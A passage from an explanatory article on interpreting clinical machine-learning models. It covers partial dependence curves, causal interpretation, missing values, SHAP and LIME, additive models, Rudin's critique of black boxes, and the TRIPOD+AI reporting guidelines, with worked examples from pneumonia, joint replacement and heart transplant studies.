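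### Product terms that stay still

The second forest in the joint replacement study had 24 extra inputs, each the product of two predictors, such as operating time and ASA class. When the program calculates partial dependence by setting operating time to 240 minutes for everyone, it also has to recompute every product that contains operating time. Otherwise each record combines the new operating time with products based on the old one.

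The invented cohort shows how much this can matter. Let L be 1 for low blood pressure and N be 1 for no statin. The four risks in the table are then exactly

0.05 + 0.15L + 0.15N + 0.15LN.

If LN is stored as a separate input and recomputed, changing everyone from normal to low pressure raises the average risk from 0.11 to 0.32, as before. If the program leaves LN as recorded, the curve no longer shows the interaction, and the average rises from 0.14 to 0.29, an increase of 0.15 instead of 0.21.

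Joachim and colleagues do not mention recomputing the products, and their results suggest they may not have. The curve for operating time spans about 0.72 on the log-odds scale in the first forest but 0.098, about a seventh as much, in the second. Two of the products containing operating time had a combined permutation importance of 18%, compared with 7% for operating time itself, so leaving them fixed would remove most of its effect. Part of the difference could also arise because the first forest's curves cover the full range of values, while the second's cover only the central 90%.

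Adding the products did not improve the forest either, as the AUC in the test patients fell from 0.678 to 0.668. Trees can represent interactions without being given products, so the finding that interactions account for half of the second forest's influence may reflect the added inputs more than it reflects surgery.

### Asthma and pneumonia

All of these errors are avoidable in principle. A harder problem arises when the data are correct, the model is accurate and the curve is properly computed, but acting on the curve would still harm patients.

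*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the programs learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

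A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home would have withheld the care that made asthma look protective. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they could have corrected the neural network for asthma, they had no way of knowing what else it had learned.

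That concern was justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, which has a separate visible curve for each predictor and for a few pairs of predictors, to 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the reason is that all three groups of patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

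A partial dependence plot of the forest would probably have revealed the asthma pattern too, which is a strong argument for drawing one. But someone has to choose to plot asthma, and plotting only the ten highest-ranked predictors could easily leave it out, because asthma is a yes/no predictor and Gini importance favours continuous ones, such as age and laboratory values. When a model will guide treatment, it makes sense to plot every predictor that doctors already consider dangerous, whatever its rank.

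Caruana argues that whether the asthma pattern is right depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should use the pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. He also warns that deleting asthma from the data does not solve the problem, because related predictors that were also in the data, such as wheezing, could carry the same pattern less visibly. He prefers to keep the predictor and edit its curve. This is easy in an additive model, but a forest has no single asthma term to edit.

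### When a curve is a causal effect

Under certain conditions, a partial dependence curve does show what would happen if doctors changed the predictor. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate causal effects without an experiment. If C stands for the other predictors, the death rate that would follow from giving everyone the value v is

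Σ_c P(death | v, c) P(c).

Partial dependence replaces P(death | v, c) with the model's predicted risk and averages over the patients on record. The two are equal if the model is correct and the other predictors meet two conditions:

1. None of them is a consequence of the predictor being plotted.
2. Together they block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for all common causes of the predictor and the outcome, including any that nobody measured.

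Zhao and Hastie therefore ask for a model that predicts well, enough subject knowledge to judge the two conditions, and a suitable plot. The data can't confirm the second condition, because they can't show whether a cause went unmeasured. Zhao and Hastie stress that such plots should not replace a randomized trial or a carefully designed observational study.

In the invented cohort, the statin lowers the average predicted risk from 0.32 to 0.11. This drop would be the drug's real effect if blood pressure were the only common cause of statin use and death, and if statins did not change blood pressure. These conditions would not both hold if doctors had withheld the drug from dying patients, which the records cannot rule out.

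Adding a predictor to a model can make a drug with no effect look protective. Suppose one ward gives every patient a statin and a chest scan, while another gives no statins and scans only patients with an infection. The statin does nothing, and infections are often fatal and equally common on both wards. A model without the scan correctly shows no effect of the statin. Once the scan is added, the statin looks protective, because all the scanned patients without a statin have infections and most of those on a statin do not. In Zhao and Hastie's terms, the scan is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and adjusting for it creates a link between statins and infection.

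### Treatments

A causal reading would be most useful for treatments, but they usually fail the second condition. Doctors choose treatments based on how ill a patient is, and much of what they see is never recorded in the database. A drug therefore tends to look damaging if doctors reserve it for the sickest patients, and protective if they withhold it from the dying.

The same problem applies to operating time. Long operations are often long because the joint is badly damaged or something has gone wrong. The 20 predictors in the joint replacement study include neither the difficulty of the operation nor the surgeon's experience. The curve is therefore not evidence that hurrying would prevent complications. Operating time is also unknown until the operation is over, so a model that needs it can't help anyone decide whether to operate.

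In the asthma case, including intensive care as a predictor may not fix the model. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, there are hardly any records of what happens to them without it, and the forest would have to extrapolate.

### Test results

Many test results are consequences of disease, not causes of death. Zhao and Hastie point out that a teacher can use students' grades to estimate how many hours they worked, but giving a student a few extra points will not change the hours already worked. Similarly, C-reactive protein may rank first in a mortality model because it reflects how inflamed a patient is. A treatment that lowered the protein without reducing the inflammation might not prevent any deaths.

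Test results also distort the curves of other predictors, because they often break the first condition. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and the risk of stroke is 0.20 with high pressure and 0.10 with normal pressure. If 60% of patients have high pressure without the drug and 20% have it with the drug, the drug lowers the average risk from 0.16 to 0.12. But if the model includes blood pressure measured during treatment, the drug's partial dependence curve is flat, because the calculation changes whether each patient takes the drug but keeps their blood pressure as recorded.

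*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows what causal researchers call the natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the effect of changing one predictor while the others keep their original values. It also proposes a total dependence plot, which lets predictors further down the causal chain change in response. For the drug, this plot would show the fall of 0.04. To draw it, the analyst has to supply a causal model of how the predictors affect one another, and a wrong model would give a wrong curve.

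The total and direct effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston housing data, Zhao and Hastie found that homes farther from the main employment centres cost more, but that the forest's predicted price fell with distance when the other characteristics stayed the same. They attribute this to buyers wanting to live close to work but away from city-centre problems such as crime.

Body mass index in the Korean study is a clinical example. The forests also included blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol, all of which obesity can worsen, so the right-hand side of the U leaves out much of the harm obesity may do through them. The survival regression adjusted for several of the same measurements, so its agreement with the curve does not remove this concern. The curve shows only how predicted risk differs between heavier and lighter people with the same blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol.

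### Missing values

A doctor's decision not to order a test is also information, and a model will use it. In the pneumonia data, blood urea nitrogen was recorded as zero for most patients, because the database used zero when nobody had done the test or staff assumed the result was normal. The additive model learned that a value of zero lowered the risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who looked healthy.

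At the low end of such a curve, a value of zero means that urea was not tested, rather than that it was low. Setting everyone to zero therefore shows what the model would predict if no doctor had thought the test worth doing. If the hospital began testing every patient on arrival, the model could no longer use the absence of a test to distinguish between patients, and predicted risks could change even though the patients were no different.

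The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because staff had entered every rate in that range as normal. A forest's partial dependence curve would still have a value at 80 beats per minute, a healthy rate, but that value would come from whichever leaves covered the gap.

Replacing missing results with the median hides the problem without removing it, because all the untested patients are then placed at one point in the middle of the range. If they are healthier than tested patients with results near the median, the forest can learn a dip in risk there, which a reader could mistake for an ideal level. An alternative is to add a yes/no predictor for whether the test was done and to draw the curve for the result using only tested patients. That curve describes a more selected group, but it uses only measured values.

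## How much of a model's behaviour the two summaries capture

A reader can judge the importance ranking and the partial dependence curves by trying to predict the model's output from them. The ranking alone is no use for this, but the reader can look up each of a patient's values on the matching curve and add the results.

### Adding up the curves

In the invented cohort, the partial dependence is 0.32 for both low pressure and no statin, and 0.11 for both normal pressure and a statin. Each figure includes the average risk of 0.20, so a reader who adds two of them has to subtract 0.20 once. For a patient with low pressure and no statin, this gives 0.32 + 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.44.

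| Group | Model | Curves added | Curves multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, no statin | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Low pressure, statin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Normal pressure, no statin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Normal pressure, statin | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The sums of the two curves explain about 95% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the rest is the interaction between blood pressure and the statin. No other pair of curves would explain noticeably more. The error can still matter for a single patient, since the sum for the safest group is less than half the model's prediction.

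The last column gives the product of the two values divided by 0.20. It comes closer because the statin cuts the predicted risk by a fairly similar proportion at both pressures, 60% at one and 75% at the other.

Friedman proposed a way to check how much of a model's behaviour partial dependence captures. The analyst computes one partial dependence function for the chosen predictor and another for all the remaining predictors together, then measures how closely their sum or product correlates with the model's predictions for the training patients. In the invented cohort, the correlation is 0.976 for the sum and 0.995 for the product, where 1 would mean that the two functions together captured everything. With 20 predictors, the second function depends on 19 of them at once, so the analyst can compute it but not plot it. A high correlation for age therefore means that the curve for age shows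 nearly all of how the model uses age, but the rest of the model may still be impossible to interpret.

Another check is to refit a boosted model using trees with only one split, which cannot represent interactions. Friedman did this for his garnet data and for a survey of shoppers' incomes. Switching from six-leaf trees to one-split trees raised the average error, as a fraction of the error from a constant guess, from 0.48 to 0.58 for the garnets but only from 0.59 to 0.60 for the incomes. The one-split income model is a sum of single-variable curves, so its partial dependence plots describe it completely.

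### A test on 13 datasets

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt predictions from curves on a larger scale. They fitted random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines to 13 real datasets and nine simulated designs. Three of the real datasets are clinical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), with 270 to 768 patients each. For each model, they computed curves on three quarters of the data, then measured how much of the variation in the model's predictions on the remaining quarter the sum of the curves explained. They adjusted only the overall level of the sum, so the score doesn't depend on any further fitting.

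Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence with accumulated local effects, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to artificial patients similar to the one being explained. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for individual patients, so they averaged these within 20 bands of each predictor to make curves. The table gives the average share of variation explained on the real datasets. For the last column, they also multiplied each curve by whatever factor made the total fit best.

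| Method | Curves as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

A reader with every partial dependence curve could therefore reproduce about 70% of the variation in a typical model's predictions. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the score fell to −0.654, much worse than always guessing the model's average prediction.

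They also proved that if the predictors are independent, adding the partial dependence curves gives the best possible sum of single-predictor curves. Any model's prediction can be split into an average, a part for each predictor and a remainder of interactions. With independent predictors, the interactions average to zero at every value of any one predictor, so no single-predictor curve can capture them. Partial dependence recovers the other parts exactly. Rescaling the curves therefore cannot help, and an improvement from rescaling is a sign that the predictors are related.

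Consistent with the proof, partial dependence did better than SHAP on all five simulated designs with independent predictors, though only by 0.005 on average. SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where predictors are correlated, by an average of 0.096. Rescaling reduced SHAP's average lead to 0.018, so most of the shortfall in partial dependence came from curves that were too steep or too flat.

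Selbæk and Hammer estimate the loss from not rescaling at 1% to 2% for the correlations typical of such data. Their results suggest a larger loss, because rescaling improved the partial dependence score on the real datasets by about 15%. Tree ensembles lost less than other models in the simulations. With a correlation of 0.85 between predictors, the unscaled sums explained 0.905 of the variation for forests and 0.885 for boosted trees, compared with 0.541 for neural networks. This may be because a tree's predictions for unrealistic patients cannot go beyond the values in its leaves, though Selbæk and Hammer did not test this.

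The averages make partial dependence look somewhat better than it is. Selbæk and Hammer removed a dataset called magic_telescope because the curves for one support vector machine rebuilt its predictions so badly that this single result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that they thereby lost the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. They also left out datasets in which more than 60% of the inputs were yes/no, a rule that would exclude many hospital datasets.

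Even a perfect score would not show that each curve is medically right. The three models of the diuretic described earlier would all get a perfect score, because each is a simple sum, yet they contradict one another.

### Rebuilding a heart transplant model

Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026), in *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, studied 50,356 US heart transplant recipients, 10% of whom died within a year. They extracted curves for single predictors and pairs of predictors from five models, including a random forest and XGBoost, using the same kind of averaging as partial dependence. They then used the recorded deaths to choose which curves to keep and how much weight to give each.

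The forest needed 22 curves, eight of them for pairs of predictors. Replacing the five models with sums of curves changed the AUC in later patients by between −0.003 and +0.011, so the sums predicted about as well as the originals. But the original AUCs were only 0.619 to 0.646, so there was little discrimination to lose. When Pigot and colleagues cut each model to between 5 and 11 single-predictor curves, none reliably kept 90% of the original's discrimination above chance. A paper that plots only the top few predictors gives readers even less information about the model.

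### One patient's score

Neither summary explains why a particular patient received a high score. Partial dependence assigns low pressure a single value for all patients, 0.12 above the average risk, although low pressure has a larger effect on the model's predictions for patients not taking a statin.

SHAP values do explain individual scores. The method starts from the average prediction, sets the predictors to the patient's own values one at a time, and records how the average changes. It then averages each predictor's contribution over every possible order. For a patient with low pressure and no statin, setting the pressure first raises the prediction from 0.20 to 0.32, and setting the pressure second raises the prediction from 0.32 to 0.50. The SHAP value for pressure is the average of these two increases, 0.15. The absence of a statin also gets 0.15, and 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 equals the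 model's prediction of 0.50. For a patient with low pressure who takes a statin, the values are +0.105 for pressure and −0.105 for the statin.

Twenty predictors can be put in more than 10¹⁸ orders, but a program called TreeExplainer uses the structure of the trees to calculate the exact averages over these orders quickly. Only one of its two versions uses the shortcut that can distort partial dependence, and the two versions scored almost identically in Selbæk and Hammer's tests.

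SHAP shares some of the faults of Gini importance. Loecher repeated the simulation in which only a two-category predictor mattered, and average SHAP values still strongly favoured the continuous predictor and those with many categories. In his harder simulation with 50 predictors, SHAP separated useful predictors from noise with an AUC of 0.66, much better than Gini importance but about the same as permutation importance. Using only out-of-bag data raised the AUC to 0.73. The forest uses the noise predictors, so their SHAP values describe the model correctly but mislead anyone looking for risk factors.

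Explanations of a single patient's predicted risk can also disagree. Padmanabhan and colleagues used both SHAP and LIME to explain one heart patient's below-average risk. SHAP gave the most weight to the type of chest pain, which lowered the prediction by 0.15. LIME attributed only 0.02 to chest pain and 0.13 to the absence of angina during exercise. A doctor who saw only one of these plots would have no way of knowing that the other weighted the factors differently.

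### Errors, new hospitals and rival models

Importance scores and partial dependence curves describe a model's predictions, so they cannot show where those predictions are wrong. In the heart transplant study, every model had a lower AUC in Black recipients than in White recipients, by 0.030 to 0.069. Race was not a predictor in the four models that Pigot and colleagues trained themselves, so those models had no importance score or curve for race. Finding the gap required comparing predictions with deaths in each group.

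Both summaries also depend on the patients used to compute them. After the US changed its rules for allocating donor hearts in 2018, the share of recipients in intensive care before the transplant rose from 29.5% in the training data to 55.1% in the latest patients. The share on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs rose from 0.6% to 6.1%. Curves averaged over the earlier patients are little help in predicting how a model will perform in such a different group, and patients at a new hospital can differ just as much.

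Equally accurate models may also have different curves. The versions rebuilt from the forest, XGBoost and the neural network all had AUCs that Pigot and colleagues could not distinguish from those of two standard additive models. But the forest's version used 14 single-predictor curves and eight predictor pairs, while the neural network's used 20 curves and ten pairs. One model's curves are therefore only one of several descriptions that fit the data about equally well.

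### Should anyone explain a black box?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should build interpretable models instead of explaining black-box ones. She reasons that an explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the model. She prefers to call most explanations "summaries of predictions". The term suits partial dependence well, because the curve is accurate as an average of the model's predictions but misleads readers who treat it as an account of how the model reaches them.

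She also has practical objections. Doctors often know something that is not in the database, and a black box makes it hard to judge how much that should change the estimated risk. Complicated models also need more data entry. If staff made mistakes in 1% of entries, about half the records for a model with 67 predictors, like the self-injury forest, would contain at least one mistake.

The most relevant alternative here is an additive model, such as the one that exposed the asthma pattern. Its curves add up to the exact prediction, usually on the log-odds scale, so they capture all of the model's behaviour. But additive models do not remove the ambiguity in the data, since the three models of the diuretic are also additive. They can also be hard to read. One in the heart transplant study had 42 curves, 20 of them for pairs of variables.

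Defenders of black boxes reply that summaries are good enough for many purposes. Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend using global summaries to check a model against medical knowledge and to look for bias and shortcuts, although they too prefer readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin concedes that even an explained black box would have revealed one such shortcut, in which a neural network had learned to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which identifies the equipment and not the disease. Summaries can also suggest hypotheses for researchers to test in other data. In the heart transplant study, the neural network's curves suggested that the risk from poor kidney function depends on how ill the patient is at the time of surgery.

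Rudin answers that a readable model could find the same patterns if it were flexible enough. This seems right for patterns involving one or two predictors. It is less obvious for interactions among several, but importance scores and single-predictor curves would not reveal those interactions either.

Selbæk and Hammer defend black-box models on grounds of accuracy. On their classification datasets, the average AUC was 0.917 for the black boxes, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.890 for the sums of partial dependence curves. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what a readable model would have shown. But they attribute the black boxes' advantage to interactions, which the curves leave out, so a doctor would be relying on the extra accuracy without an explanation of where it came from.

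### Do readable models lose accuracy?

On clinical tables, the loss is often small or absent.

| Study | Outcome | Additive model, AUC | Black box, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigot and colleagues | Death after heart transplant | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.846 |
| Selbæk and Hammer | Average over mixed datasets | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The black box is the best of the five original models in the first row, a random forest in the second and an average of four types of model in the third. The additive model in the third row had no curves for pairs of variables, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

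The largest comparison, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), tested an additive model with pairwise interactions on 300 tabular datasets, few of them medical. The model ranked 7th of 32 methods for classification and 11th of 29 for regression, close to the best boosted trees. However, it used every possible pair of predictors, and few doctors would find that many plots readable.

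They also tested how well the model performed when regions were missing from its training data. Its accuracy fell less than that of LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 18 of 22 datasets. This is only modest evidence that an additive model would lose less accuracy when moved between hospitals, because two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage and an algorithm chose the missing regions to be difficult.

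Readable models are sometimes less accurate than tree ensembles. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that XGBoost predicted falls in hospital better than a readable model, although the readable model was still substantially better than the tool in use. Whether a loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on its size and on what doctors will do with the score, so it makes sense to fit both kinds of model and compare them.

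Rudin suggested two ways to make such comparisons compulsory. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. The weaker would only require organizations to report how accurate readable models were on the same task.

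### What reporting guidelines ask for

The main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models asks for neither importance scores nor effect curves. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items that papers should report, whether the model is a regression or a forest. Several cover what the two summaries leave out:

- the full model, as a formula, code or a working program, so that others can compute predictions for new patients
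- performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups such as ethnic groups
- any differences between hospitals, if the researchers examined them
- differences between the patients used to develop the model and those used to test it
- any rebalancing of a rare outcome, and how the researchers recalibrated the risks afterwards

The item on rebalancing would help readers interpret predicted risks near one half for a rare complication, as in the joint replacement study. The first item matters most for interpretation, because anyone who has the model can draw any curve, test any subgroup and check a published plot. The checklist sets a minimum for transparency and does not measure quality, so a bad model can satisfy every item.

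In their 2026 primer, Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend combining several explanation methods, adding individual curves or two-predictor plots to partial dependence, and keeping interpretation within the range of the recorded data. They also warn against using partial dependence when predictors are highly correlated. Following this advice strictly would rule out partial dependence for many clinical datasets.

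TRIPOD+AI recommends that researchers explain why they chose a type of model, but not that they report how a readable model would have performed on the same patients. Rudin's weaker proposal would require only that they report this performance.
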